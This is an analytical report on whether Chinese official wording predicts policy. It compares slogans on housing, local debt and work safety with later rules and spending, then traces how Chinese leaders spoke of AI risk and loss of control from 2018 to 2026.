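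Chang and colleagues then applied the trained model to pairs of directives on AI from 1980 to 2024. They found 36 expansions and 10 restrictions under Hu Jintao, and 1,147 expansions, 86 restrictions and 18 reversals under Xi. They conclude that China's AI policy has not been the steady tightening that Western media often describe.

The figures do not establish this, because a directive counts as an expansion whether it gives AI companies more duties or more money. A directive counts as a restriction if it requires less of people or covers less. A government that was steadily tightening its rules could therefore produce almost nothing but expansions. To separate promotion from control, someone would have to sort the 1,147 expansions by what they expanded.

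Comparing levels of government is more useful for forecasting. Policy changed direction in 9.7 per cent of national pairs and 7.6 per cent of ministerial pairs, but in only 1.6 per cent of provincial pairs. Most provincial documents continued or implemented an existing policy, although provinces varied: the share that changed direction was 15.5 per cent in Anhui and 0.5 per cent in Jilin. An analyst looking for a new policy should still usually give one national directive more weight than a dozen provincial ones that repeat it.

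The benchmark tests whether a reader can recognize a change after the government has published both documents, so it does not measure whether anyone could have predicted the second from the first. It could still help forecasters by supplying a large number of dated outcomes, including the many cases in which nothing changed.

### Word counts, spending and pollution

The annual work reports of local governments seem ideal for testing whether official wording predicts policy, because they come out on known dates in much the same format and can be compared with figures on spending or pollution. Researchers usually count words such as "emissions" or "environmental protection", divide by the length of the report, and test whether places that use them more later spend more or have cleaner air.

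The difficulty is reverse causation, in which the outcome produces the wording. For example, a city might have an exceptionally smoggy autumn, and in January its mayor might mention air pollution thirty times instead of the usual ten. The next autumn, the weather is closer to normal and the air improves as a result. A researcher who compared the two years would find that the words came before the improvement, even though they were a response to the smog and did not cause the air to improve.

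A related problem is that a local government usually presents its budget at the same annual meeting as its work report. If it has decided to build a sewage plant, the plant will appear in both, so counting words in the report does not show that they caused the spending. This hardly matters to an investor who wants to know where plants will be built, because any sign that comes early enough will do. But someone who wants to know whether the leadership can change behaviour by changing its wording needs to separate the effect of the words from the effect of the decision behind them.

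The studies of environmental inspections could compare inspected cities with cities not yet inspected, but a national formulation reaches every province within days, so there is no such comparison group. Researchers can at least compare places that had similar pollution and income before the wording changed, and use data from monitors that local officials do not control.

In *The Rule of Discourse*, Zhao and Zhang (2025) tried to account for circumstances when studying China's zero-COVID policy. They collected 22,188 paragraphs about the epidemic that 14 official accounts posted on Weibo between November 2021 and November 2022. They used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, to identify several kinds of message. "Imperative" messages announced central policy or the punishment of lax officials, and "directive" ones urged a return to work and growth. Zhao and Zhang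 compared the weekly amount of each kind with an Oxford University index of how strict the controls were, adjusting for the previous week's strictness, infections, deaths, vaccinations and online searches about fever. Imperative wording was associated with stricter controls and directive wording with looser ones, while ideological praise had no significant effect. Sorting messages by function improves on counting slogans, but the estimates are fragile. The full model fits 20 coefficients to 53 weeks, and imperative wording has no significant effect when it is the only kind included. Some imperative messages, such as announcements that officials have lost their posts for lax controls, also partly record the policy they are supposed to predict.

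The wording of the *People's Daily* often follows events over longer periods too. *Word Embeddings Track Social Group Changes Across 70 Years in China* (Ma, Peng and Zhu, 2025) found that the newspaper's portrayal of rich and poor and of men and women shifted sharply with political upheavals, while its portrayal of ethnic groups and of the old and young stayed fairly stable.

Signals about individual leaders have the same weakness. The newsletter on the Policy Change Index introduced a second measure, which uses language models to track how close 28 senior politicians appear to be to Xi in the *People's Daily*. The score of Qin Gang, then foreign minister, began to fall in late June 2023, weeks before rumours of his removal spread. The Policy Change Index team presents this as a possible prediction. But a minister who has lost his leader's trust stops appearing at events, so the newspaper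 has less to print about him. The measure may therefore have detected a fall already under way rather than predicted it, which would still be useful if most outsiders had not yet noticed.

### Selective publication and writing to the measure

Researchers can study only what the Party publishes. The corpus that Chang and colleagues use excludes classified documents and internal Party material. If the leadership privately tells officials to stop enforcing a policy, the old directive stays in the corpus with no record of the reversal, and an analyst would count the policy as continuing. Selective publication can also make official wording look more reliable than it is, because when an internal instruction fails and the government publishes neither the instruction nor the result, the test omits the failure.

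Officials also respond to being measured, so drafters may include a new phrase to pass the Party's checks on wording even when their office plans to do nothing about it. In the invented example, new wording appeared in 10 per cent of the 80 fields where policy did not change. If drafters learned that their superiors were looking for it, and the figure rose to 40 per cent, it would appear in 32 of them. The chance of policy change where the wording appeared would then fall from about 56 per cent to 24 per cent, even though the leadership's plans were the same.

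A phrase may be informative in the week a plenum adopts it and nearly useless a year later, after every county has copied it into its reports. Analysts should therefore date a phrase from its first authoritative use and give little weight to later documents that merely repeat it.

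## Three risk-prevention slogans compared with money, rules and results

China's leaders have warned for years, in largely unchanged words, about property speculation, hidden local government debt and deaths at work. In each case officials eventually took steps that outsiders can date, such as limiting loans, issuing bonds or prosecuting managers, so we can roughly compare the leadership's words with what the government then did.

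### "Housing is for living in, not for speculation"

The housing slogan dates from the December 2016 Central Economic Work Conference, the annual meeting where the leadership sets economic policy for the coming year. Xinhua's *China vows to curb real estate bubble in 2017* (2016) translated it as "Houses are built to be inhabited, not for speculation". The leaders promised to use land, tax, finance and legislation to build a long-term system to curb a property bubble and prevent erratic swings in the market. Xi repeated the slogan in his report to the 2017 congress.

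Local governments acted first. According to the law blog Sinoblawg, they introduced a growing number of restrictions on the property market in 2017, citing the slogan to justify them, and these measures quickly cooled prices in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and many smaller cities. The citations don't prove that the slogan caused the restrictions, because a mayor who already wanted lower prices would have cited it too.

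In 2020 regulators introduced the "three red lines", which limited how much developers could borrow. The three tests compared a developer's liabilities with its assets, its net debt with its equity, and its cash with its short-term debt. The more tests a company failed, the less new debt it could take on. Many developers had been paying for land and construction with new loans and with money from buyers of unbuilt flats. A company that could not borrow more depended more on those buyers, who had good reason not to buy if they doubted that it would finish their flats. According to the South China Morning Post, the rules triggered widespread bond defaults by large private developers, including Evergrande, and threatened the banks that had lent to the sector. Property had once accounted for more than a quarter of national economic growth.

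The slogan hardly changed during these years. The Politburo reviews the economy every April and July, and all nine of these reviews from 2019 to April 2023 mentioned it, according to The Edge Singapore. An analyst reading the slogan in April 2020 could not have told from it that regulators were about to cut off developers' credit.

In July 2022 the Politburo repeated the slogan but added that local governments should take responsibility for "guaranteeing the delivery of homes". The added instruction indicated that unfinished flats had become a problem the leadership could not leave to developers. MacroBusiness' *Housing is for living in, not for speculation* (2022), an Australian commentary that quoted Goldman Sachs on the meeting, nevertheless concluded that property policy had not changed.

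The Politburo dropped the slogan in July 2023. Developers' shares rallied, according to a report carried by the American radio station WHBL, but many analysts were more cautious. Wu (2023) reported warnings that the omission did not amount to a policy reversal, and the newsletter Sinocism pointed out that the phrase had been missing from other meetings' readouts and had later returned. This omission was more significant than those because the phrase had regularly appeared in the April and July readouts. The surrounding text had also changed. The Asia Business Daily's *China, No Large-Scale Stimulus... Real Estate Speculation Warning Removed* reported that the leaders now spoke of major changes in supply and demand and said that property policy should be "adjusted and optimized". They were also more pessimistic about the whole economy. Pekingnology's *It's the economy* (2023), an annotated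 translation of the readout, contrasts its "new challenges" with the good start to the year that the Politburo had described in April.

Property was still weak in 2025. The National Bureau of Statistics of China, in its *Statistical Communiqué* for 2025, put the land supplied for real estate that year at 62,000 hectares, compared with 110,000 in 2016. Foreign investment in real estate fell by 46.2 per cent in 2025. Households' medium- and long-term consumer loans, which include mortgages, grew by only 0.2 trillion yuan, to 48.7 trillion. The leadership had promised in 2016 to curb the bubble and prevent erratic swings. It ended the boom but did not prevent a very large swing downwards.

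### Hidden local government debt

Since 2015 Chinese law has allowed local governments to borrow only by issuing bonds within a quota. Many avoided this limit by borrowing through financing vehicles, companies they own that raise money for roads, industrial parks and other projects. Hidden debt is borrowing that a local government is liable for but does not record as its own. The Politburo pledged in July 2017 to stop this debt from growing.

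The pledge is hard to judge because the size of the debt depends on what is counted. The government put hidden debt at 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023, counting only what it accepted as its own responsibility. The International Monetary Fund estimated that financing vehicles owed 60 trillion yuan in total that year, according to Caixin Global (2024), a Chinese financial news service. Some vehicles own toll roads or water companies and can repay part of their loans from income. But if a large vehicle could not pay, its city might find it very hard to let it fail.

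The choice of figure changes the whole picture of Chinese public finance. CGTN (2024), the state broadcaster's international channel, gave this official breakdown for the end of 2023:

| Debt | Trillion yuan |
|---|---|
| National government | 30 |
| Local government, recorded | 40.7 |
| Local government, hidden | 14.3 |
| Total | 85 |

The total equalled 67.5 per cent of China's GDP, which implies a GDP of about 126 trillion yuan. Replacing the official figure for hidden debt with the IMF's 60 trillion would raise the total to about 131 trillion, or 104 per cent of GDP. That is an upper estimate, because it counts all the vehicles' debt as government debt.

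Press comparisons of local debt figures can be misleading. Fortune (2024) compared Beijing's figure of $5.6 trillion for local government debt with an IMF figure of $8.4 trillion, as if both measured the same debt. At the exchange rate of the time, $5.6 trillion was roughly the 40.7 trillion yuan of recorded local debt, while $8.4 trillion matched the 60 trillion yuan owed by financing vehicles.

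From 2023 the central government relied increasingly on debt swaps. Suppose a city's financing vehicle owes 100 million yuan at 6 per cent interest. The city issues 100 million yuan of its own bonds at 2.5 per cent and uses the money to repay the loan. Annual interest falls from 6 million yuan to 2.5 million, and the official count of hidden debt falls by 100 million yuan. The city still owes 100 million yuan, but the debt is now on its books.

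Local governments received more than 2.2 trillion yuan of bond quotas in 2023, and a further 1.2 trillion in 2024, to resolve hidden debt and pay overdue bills to businesses (Caixin Global, 2024). The largest programme came on 8 November 2024, when the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approved 6 trillion yuan of new quota. Its resolution was three sentences long. The finance minister, Lan Fo'an, gave the details in a written explanation, translated in NPC Observer's *Finance Minister's Explanation of China's Local Debt Swap Plan*. The quota came in instalments of 2 trillion yuan a year, so 2026 is its last year (Zhou and Ouyang, 2024, *Increased local govt debt quota approved*). Local governments could also use 800 billion yuan a year from other bonds for five years, which brought the package to 10 trillion.

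RTHK's *NPC approves bill to raise local govt debt ceiling* (2024) reported Lan as saying that hidden debt would fall from 14.3 trillion yuan to 2.3 trillion by 2028. The package covers 10 trillion yuan of that reduction. The other 2 trillion is shanty-town redevelopment debt, which local governments are to repay from 2029 on its original schedule. The government is therefore likely to come close to its target, but mostly by converting hidden debt into officially recorded debt. Xinhua's *China's top legislature approves bill to raise local gov't debt ceiling* (2024) reported that the legislature raised the ceiling on local governments' special-purpose debt by the same 6 trillion yuan, from 29.52 trillion to 35.52 trillion.

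Recording the debt still helps, because interest costs fall and lenders can see what a city owes. But Caixin Global's *China's Multitrillion-Dollar Salve for Local Government Hidden Debt* (2024) found that some local governments were still creating hidden debt by raising money without authorization, years after the leadership had told them to stop. Some were also restructuring or delaying repayment, because they had to both reduce debt and support growth. S&P Ratings (China)'s *What Signal is Sent by the 10-trillion-RMB Debt-Relieving Package?* (2024) reports that the State Council's swap proposal called for stronger accountability for local authorities. Even so, a local leader who had borrowed secretly might conclude that the borrowing had brought him roads and growth, and that his successor would be allowed to refinance the loans cheaply.

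The two financial slogans also worked against each other. Local governments earn much of their income by selling land to developers. When regulators restricted developers' borrowing in the name of the housing slogan, they reduced demand for that land and made it harder for local governments to repay their debts.

### The "red line" on work safety

In June 2013, after a fire at a poultry plant in Jilin, Xi said that human lives must never be sacrificed for development and called this a red line that nobody could cross. In December 2016, the CPC Central Committee and State Council's *中共中央 国务院关于推进安全生产领域改革发展的意见* (2016) repeated the formula but replaced "human lives" with "safety".

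The policy is older than the slogan. In 2004 the government began setting "death ceilings", limits on how many accidental deaths a province could have in a year. Exceeding a ceiling could hurt officials' chances of promotion. In *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (American Economic Association, 2017), the economist Raymond Fisman discusses his research on the programme with Yongxiang Wang. They found that provinces reported suspiciously many totals just under their ceilings, which suggests that some officials manipulated the numbers. But deaths fell further in provinces that also made city officials' careers depend on safety, so the ceilings may also have saved lives.

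Enforcement has continued. In 2025 the State Council's Work Safety Commission sent 22 task forces to evaluate and inspect safety work across the country, according to China Daily. Prosecutors charged 16,648 people with endangering workplace safety between January 2023 and June 2026 (China Daily, *China prosecutors chart work on workplace safety violations*, 2026), an average of nearly 4,800 a year.

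Officially recorded accident deaths have fallen a long way, but a change in how they are counted exaggerates the fall. Hong Kong Free Press (2016) cited an official total of 66,000 deaths in 2015, half the number in 2002. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué* for 2016 gave 43,062, an apparent drop of 35 per cent in one year. According to a footnote, the work safety administration had stopped counting accidents unrelated to production.

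Shine's *Workplace accidents continue to decline* (2017) gave the administration's own, slightly lower figure of 41,000 deaths for 2016 and described it as a fall of 4.1 per cent. This implies a comparable figure of about 42,800 for 2015, so the new definition removed an estimated 23,000 deaths from that year's count. The same calculation for accidents gives the second row of the table.

| Year | Deaths | Accidents | Accidents with at least 10 deaths |
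|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, old count | 66,000 | 282,000 | 38 |
| 2015, new count (calculated) | about 42,800 | about 63,700 | 38 |
| 2016 | 41,000 | 60,000 | 32 |
| 2025 | 18,261 | over 19,800 | 9 |

The last column is probably the most reliable, because the change of definition did not affect it and an accident that kills ten people is hard to hide. It supports the official claim of improvement. The death rate in industrial, mining and commercial companies also supports that claim. It fell from 1.702 per 100,000 employees in 2016 to 1.040 in 2025, a drop of 39 per cent. Total deaths fell by 58 per cent over the same period, according to the statistics bureau. Part of the decline may come from the property slump, since construction is one of the most dangerous industries and fewer building sites mean fewer accidents. Deaths had also already halved between 2002 and 2015, so the whole trend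 cannot be due to the slogan.

There is some doubt about the figures because of how officials compile them. Until 2015, accident reports passed upwards level by level and industry by industry. The State Council Work Safety Commission Office's *国务院安委会办公室关于实行生产安全事故统计联网直报的紧急通知* (2015), an urgent notice to the provinces, described the results as slow and inaccurate. From January 2016, county safety regulators had to enter accidents directly into a national online system. This bypassed the city and provincial officials who might have altered the numbers on the way up, but the county officials who enter an accident may also be blamed for it.

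### Accidents that interrupted the trend

Disasters continued while the totals fell. In June 2025 an explosion at a fireworks company in Linli county, Hunan, killed nine people, one short of the number needed to count among that year's major accidents. The investigators blamed the local government for caring more about output and scale than safety, and found that a supposedly independent assessor had issued a false safety report. The province disciplined 32 officials, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *湖南烟花爆炸事故调查报告出炉 32公职人员被追责问责*. In January 2026 a pressure vessel exploded at a steel plant in Baotou, Inner Mongolia, and killed ten. The authorities held 62 people accountable, according to Global Times' *62 held accountable as investigations reveal cause of Inner Mongolia steel plant*.

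On 22 May 2026 a gas explosion at the Liushenyu coal mine in Shanxi killed at least 82 people. It was China's deadliest mining accident since 2009, according to National Herald's *China detains officials after coal mine tragedy; Xi urges stronger safety inspections*. The nine major accidents of 2025 killed 129 people in total, according to emergency ministry figures cited in Jiang (2026), *Workplace accidents and deaths decline in 2025*. Coal mines nationally recorded 0.045 deaths per million tonnes that year. At that rate, mining Shanxi's entire annual output of about 1.3 billion tonnes would kill about 59 people, fewer than died in this one explosion. Yet the explosion would add less than half a per cent to a national total of 18,000 deaths. A fall in total deaths is therefore weak evidence about the danger of a rare disaster.

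Regulators had penalized the mine's company at least five times in five years, according to Global Times' *State Council investigation team opens public reporting channels for Shanxi coal mine* (2026). Investigators found that the number of workers shown on its information boards did not match the number underground, and that its maps did not match the mine. The county's Party chief, Zhao Yongjin, had inspected the mine a few months before the explosion and came under investigation soon after it, according to Zhang's *In China's coal country, party chief called to account after fatal safety failures* (2026).

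The response included much familiar language. Six days after the explosion, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing opened the annual workplace safety month by urging officials to uphold the "bottom line" of safe development, according to the State Council (2026). Other measures were more specific. Shanxi began a province-wide campaign against hidden dangers in coal mines, and the emergency ministry published revised criteria for major hazards in coal mines, effective 1 July. Two provisions cover working in excessive gas and failing to drain it. In July the authorities began a corruption investigation into the top mine-safety official of a major coal region, according to ABC News' *China investigates mine-safety official for corruption after deadly gas explosion* (2026).

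### Four explanations for why a slogan gains force

| | Housing | Hidden local debt | Work safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | December 2016 | July 2017 | June 2013 |
| Repetition | Every April and July Politburo review from 2019 to April 2023 | Renewed with the debt packages of 2023 and 2024 | In central documents and after accidents |
| First binding rule | City restrictions in 2017; limits on developers' debt in 2020 | Legal limits on borrowing, older than the pledge | Work safety law, older than the slogan |
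| Money or staff moved | Developers lost access to credit | 10 trillion yuan of bonds, 2024–28 | Inspectors; 22 central task forces in 2025 |
| Measured result | Boom ended; developers defaulted | Hidden debt due to fall to 2.3 trillion yuan by 2028, mostly through swaps | Official deaths down 58 per cent, 2016–25 |
| Retreat | Slogan dropped in July 2023 | None in wording; old debts made official | None in wording |

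These three cases were not picked at random, and they are too few to establish how often slogans lead to action. Even if only half of all slogans led to action, three picked at random would all do so one time in eight. Three cases are also too few to separate four explanations from one another. They can only show that a slogan sometimes gains force without one of the conditions, or achieves little despite having it.

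All three slogans had a responsible ministry, so having one does not explain the differences between them. The central bank and the housing ministry supervised developers' borrowing, the finance ministry was in charge of local debt, and the emergency management ministry now oversees work safety. A responsible ministry may still be necessary, but these cases cannot test that because none lacked one.

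A measurable target fits the evidence better, provided that the officials being judged do not produce the measurement. Regulators could calculate the three red lines from developers' accounts, and banks could act on the results without consulting local officials. Developers could disguise some of their debts, but enough of them failed the tests for the rules to have an enormous effect. Local governments were the main source of information about their own hidden debt, and the gap between 14.3 and 60 trillion yuan shows how much the total depended on what they and Beijing agreed to count. Work safety falls in between, because a death is easier to establish than a government's liability for a loan, but county officials still report the deaths.

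The evidence on penalties for officials is mixed. Penalties have been heaviest and most public in work safety, where results have improved, and Fisman and Wang's comparison of provinces suggests that penalties contributed. But they also gave officials a reason to falsify their reports, and they did not prevent the explosion at Liushenyu. The three red lines had the most dramatic effect of any measure here, and they worked mainly by restricting companies' credit rather than by punishing officials.

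The government enforced the housing slogan even though it threatened one of the economy's largest industries, so a slogan can be enforced despite conflicting with growth. Such conflict seems to matter more for how long the leadership keeps enforcing the slogan. It tolerated the damage to developers for about three years before it dropped the phrase. Local governments went on borrowing secretly because they still needed to pay for growth, and Beijing eventually let them refinance much of the debt. In coal mining, the authorities tightened safety enforcement while encouraging record output to secure the country's energy supply, so a mine manager who slowed production to drain gas was following the safety instruction but working against the one on output.

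## What Chinese leaders have said about AI risk since 2018

Chinese leaders talk about AI mainly as a source of growth, and until 2026 they usually mentioned its risks only briefly, near the end of a text. In July 2026 Xi discussed the risks at greater length, and told an international audience in Shanghai that governments must guard against "loss of control" (失控). Much of the wording around that warning was older, and some had appeared in regulators' documents before Xi used it.

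### Risk language before 2025

The Politburo held its first study session on AI on 31 October 2018 and its second in April 2025, according to a translator's note in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), published by Georgetown University's CSET. The title of an English translation of the 2018 readout refers to the "healthy development" of AI. Xi still called for "healthy and orderly development" in 2025, and "safe, reliable and controllable" is another phrase carried over from earlier.

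In January 2019, less than three months after the first session, Xi addressed provincial and ministerial leaders at a seminar on bottom-line thinking. CSIS's *Improve Prevention and Control Capabilities, Focus on Preventing and Resolving Major Risks* translates the official summary. Xi discussed risks in politics, ideology, the economy, science, society, foreign affairs and the Party itself. On science, he asked for an "early warning and monitoring system" and for faster legislation on AI, gene editing, medical diagnostics, autonomous driving, drones and service robots.

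AI was one item in a list of six, and the summary mentions no specific harm that it might cause. Most of the science passage concerns national laboratories, duplicated research and China's ability to innovate independently. Xi may have wanted the system to warn of technological weakness as much as of dangerous inventions.

In 2024 the Central Committee's Third Plenum adopted a broad decision that included the governance of cyberspace. Zhuang Rongwen, head of the Cyberspace Administration of China, explained its implications to Xinhua that August. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by Concordia AI, he first discussed Chinese-made large models and computing power, then applications. He then promised to maintain "safety/security bottom lines" by developing standards for safety testing and emergency response. He listed leaks of personal information, fake content and violations of intellectual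 property as misuses, all familiar problems for an internet regulator.

Lower-level bodies were already discussing more alarming possibilities. In July 2024 Xinhua published an article on AI agents that might deceive people and escape human control. In September a national standards committee issued a framework that covered the use of AI for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the possibility of AI becoming uncontrollable.

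### From the April 2025 session to the five-year plan

The official topic of the April 2025 session was the "development and supervision" of AI, but the readout is mostly about development. Xi discussed chips, basic software, data, industry and education before risk, which takes up the seventh of eight paragraphs and about a tenth of the Chinese text.

In that paragraph Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented" opportunities and "unprecedented" risks. The Chinese uses a slightly different word for the risks, 前所未遇, which means that nobody has encountered them before. He asked officials to speed up work on laws, policies and ethical rules, and to build a system for "technology monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response" (CSIS translation, *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping*).

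Xi had asked for monitoring and early warning in 2019, and Zhuang had mentioned emergency response in 2024. In April 2025 Xi combined the three and applied them specifically to AI. Emergency response is the most interesting because officials need it only if prevention has failed. The readout does not specify the kind of emergency, which could be anything from a wave of faked videos to an AI system that nobody can shut down.

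Eleven months later, a slightly reworded version of the phrase appeared in the 15th Five-Year Plan. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), which examines all 30 mentions of AI in the plan, quotes a call for "full AI lifecycle risk management" that includes "safety monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response". Inclusion in the plan gave the phrase higher official standing, but it still did not require AI companies to do anything.

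The previous five-year plan briefly mentioned innovation in AI safety technology, according to the newsletter, although a heading in the same newsletter says the new plan is the first to include AI safety. The new plan has more detail, including provisions to strengthen algorithm registration and security assessments.

The only specific risks it names are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. It leaves out loss of control, biological weapons and AI-assisted cyberattacks, all of which the standards committee had covered in 2024. Concordia AI thinks general mechanisms make sense in a document that has to last five years. This is a fair defence, but the three risks the drafters chose to name were all problems that regulators already dealt with.

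The plan also calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". AGI usually means an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, though the Chinese term (通用人工智能) can also mean just general-purpose AI. The plan says much more about jobs than about any danger from such a system. In several places, it asks officials to monitor AI's effects on employment, help people keep their jobs and retrain those who lose them. Such unemployment would result from AI working well, so it calls for different precautions from an AI that malfunctions or disobeys.

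Other reports to the legislature that month contained smaller changes:

- Premier Li Qiang's work report called for "improving AI governance", the first language of this kind in a government work report.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up work on a framework for preventing and controlling AI safety risks. A year earlier it had referred only to "integrating safety and ethics" into AI research and applications.
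- The legislature's Standing Committee again promised to strengthen "legislative research" on AI, but gave AI a sentence of its own instead of a place in a list.

Individual officials and delegates were sometimes more specific. The minister of industry and information technology told reporters that AI must "remain under the control of people". Miao Wei, a former head of the same ministry, proposed an emergency mechanism involving several departments, with regular drills, which goes well beyond the plan's wording. Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin, warned that AI with "superhuman" abilities could escape human control. He was not repeating Xi's public language, since Xi first spoke publicly of AI and loss of control four months later. But Qi also called for more use of AI in cyber defence, which is his company's business.

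### What the January 2026 readout left out

On 30 January 2026 the Politburo held a study session on "future industries", which include quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain–computer interfaces and robots with AI. CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping* (2026) translates the readout that Xinhua issued the next day. The readout's only mention of safety is that Xi wanted officials to balance development and security, regulate effectively and "guard against related risks".

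The Party journal *Qiushi* published the full speech four months later, in its 1 June issue, as CGTN (2026) had announced the day before. In it, Xi asks officials to prepare for new kinds of risk such as "technology out of control" (技术失控), breaches of ethics and abuse of data. He also repeats word for word the April 2025 phrase on monitoring, warning and response. The passage comes in the last of five points. Xi was talking about new technologies in general, and the only AI he mentioned by name was the "embodied" kind used in robots.

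Anyone who relied on the readout in February would have thought that Xi had not mentioned loss of control. He may have mentioned it in January and the readout's drafters cut it, or editors may have added it before publication. His speech to scientists on 8 July makes the first explanation more likely. Hubei Daily (2026) printed the speech and a summary of it on the same page. In his passage on ethics and safety, Xi names AI and warns of its "double-edged sword" effect, but the summary of that passage omits both.

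Leadership statements are hard to compare over time because only summaries of the 2018 and April 2025 sessions are public, while the full text is available for three of Xi's speeches in 2026. Some of the apparent increase in concern may therefore come from fuller publication. Xi could have talked about loss of control in 2025, or even in 2018, without outsiders learning of it.

### Two speeches in July 2026

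The speech of 8 July opened a meeting of about 4,300 people, including members of China's two national science academies. The last of Xi's six points was about ethics and safety. He said that the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies was increasingly apparent, and asked for ethical standards in AI and the life sciences. He also called for better risk assessment, monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

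In *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), the consultancy Trivium China described this as a change in tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". That is a strong reading of a familiar metaphor, since calling AI a double-edged sword also implies that it has benefits. But Xi did say that the double-edged effect was already visible, whereas in April 2025 he had spoken of risks nobody had encountered.

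Nine days later he gave the keynote address at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, speaking as China's president. In the speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026), he made safety the second of four points. He said that AI should be a "trusted tool" and must always be under human control. He asked governments to take seriously its "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), which seem to mean dangers that arise within an AI system and those that follow from its use. At the end he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly the measures against loss of control must be improved. In the official English version, which weakens this link, he asks governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

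Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, calls this Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. In the same collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, notes that leaders used to mention safety at the end of their remarks or only in passing. A change in where safety appears is easier to verify than a change in tone, and this one happened within days, since safety had still come last on 8 July.

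Much of the rest had appeared before. "Inherent" risks were already a category in the standards committee's 2024 framework, and the industry minister had spoken of human control in March. Xi used the same characters for the monitoring phrase as in April 2025, but put "laws and regulations" in front of it. On 8 July, he had used a looser version. If the leadership had fixed the wording as it does for an established formulation, he would probably have used the same words both times.

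Xi did not define loss of control in either January or July. His insistence on human control suggests that he meant AI systems that people can no longer direct, but he gave no example and did not say how likely he thought this was. He was addressing foreign guests at a conference where China was promoting a new international AI organization, and in the same paragraph he objected to countries that put their own security above that of others. The speech is therefore weaker evidence of what ministries had been told to do than a plenum decision would be.

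### Where the "bottom line" appears

Xi has not directly applied "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维) to AI in any of these texts. He came closest at the 2019 seminar, where the phrase was the theme of the meeting and AI came up in one sentence. The phrase does not appear in the April 2025 readout or the three 2026 speeches.

| Occasion | Kind of text | Place given to AI risk or safety | Bottom-line wording |
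|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar, January 2019 | Summary of Xi's speech | One of six fields needing legislation | "Bottom-line thinking", about major risks in general |
| Zhuang interview, August 2024 | Regulator's remarks to Xinhua | Last of three aims | "Safety/security bottom lines", about AI |
| Study session, April 2025 | Readout | Seventh of eight paragraphs | None |
| Study session, January 2026 | Xi's full speech | Last of five points | None |
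| Meeting of scientists, 8 July 2026 | Xi's full speech | Last of six points | None |
| World AI Conference, 17 July 2026 | Xi's full speech | Second of four points, and the closing | "Safety bottom line", about AI |

Xi did not use the phrase "bottom-line thinking" about AI on these occasions, but that finding does not cover the State Council's documents or every minister's speeches. Other leaders and ministries may well have used it about AI. In 2019 Xi listed it among six kinds of thinking that officials should master, which gives them a reason to mention it whenever they discuss risk.

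The "safety bottom line" (安全底线) that Xi mentioned in Shanghai is related to bottom-line thinking but narrower. Bottom-line thinking starts from the worst case, while a safety bottom line is a minimum that officials must maintain. A regulator can maintain one by testing chatbots for leaks of personal data, as Zhuang's remarks suggest, without considering any catastrophe.

It is also a stock expression. The *Hubei Daily* page that carried Xi's speech to scientists also carried a Xinhua article on the national science prizes. The article credited new materials and mineral exploration with helping to "build a firm bottom line" for energy security. Xi used the same verb and noun about AI nine days later. The wording does not suggest that he thought AI more dangerous than an energy shortage.

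Readers of the official English would miss the connection because neither translation uses the words "bottom line". Beijing Review's *Safeguarding National Security* (2020) translates the theme of the 2019 seminar as "worst-case scenario thinking", and the English version of the Shanghai speech translates the "safety bottom line" as "the line of security".

### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses *anquan* (安全) for both "safety" and "security". In English, AI safety usually means preventing AI from causing harm by accident or by acting against people's intentions, while security means protection against hostile people or states. Translators into English must choose between the two, even though the Chinese speaker may not have. Sinica's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026), a podcast recorded shortly after the conference, calls this an "untranslatable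 problem".

The official translators of the Shanghai speech chose differently from one sentence to the next:

| Chinese | Closer translation | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 安全可控 | *Anquan* and controllable | "secure and controllable" |
| 国家安全 | National *anquan* | "national security" |
| 发展和安全并重 | Equal weight to development and *anquan* | "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" |
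| 安全、可靠、可控 | *Anquan*, reliable and controllable | "safe, secure and controllable" |

In the last row, "reliable" is missing and *anquan* seems to have been translated twice. More importantly, in the third row Xi spoke of giving development and *anquan* equal weight, which resembles the "equal emphasis" wording he had tried without success in 2014. In January and on 8 July 2026 he used the approved formula about integrating the two. An analyst reading only English would not notice that he had departed from it in Shanghai.

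"Controllable" (可控) is ambiguous too. Arcesati notes that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi used it in two senses in April 2025. He asked for an "autonomous, controllable" system of AI hardware and software, meaning one that foreign suppliers could not cut off, and later, in the paragraph on risk, he said that AI itself must be controllable.

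A promise to make AI *anquan* and controllable could therefore lead one official to test whether a model obeys its operators, another to censor its answers and a third to buy Chinese chips. All three could say they were following Xi's instructions. Context sometimes narrows the meaning, as when Xi mentions malicious use or loss of control, but the five-year plan's examples mainly concern data and false content. Counts of "safety" in English translations are particularly unreliable, because they partly depend on how often the translator chose "security" instead.

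## What followed the AI risk language in rules, institutions and spending

Between February 2025 and November 2026, Chinese authorities issued much guidance on AI risk but imposed few new duties on AI companies. They did not start a campaign against the more extreme dangers, such as an AI system that escapes human control or helps someone build a biological weapon. Their most restrictive step was a set of draft export controls in October 2026, and safety was only one of the reasons for it.

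### Emergency planning and a safety institute

In February 2025, two months before the Politburo's second session on AI, the central authorities revised the National Emergency Response Plan, the general plan for disasters, and added AI to the risks it covers. The plan assigns tasks to government bodies but sets no requirements for AI developers.

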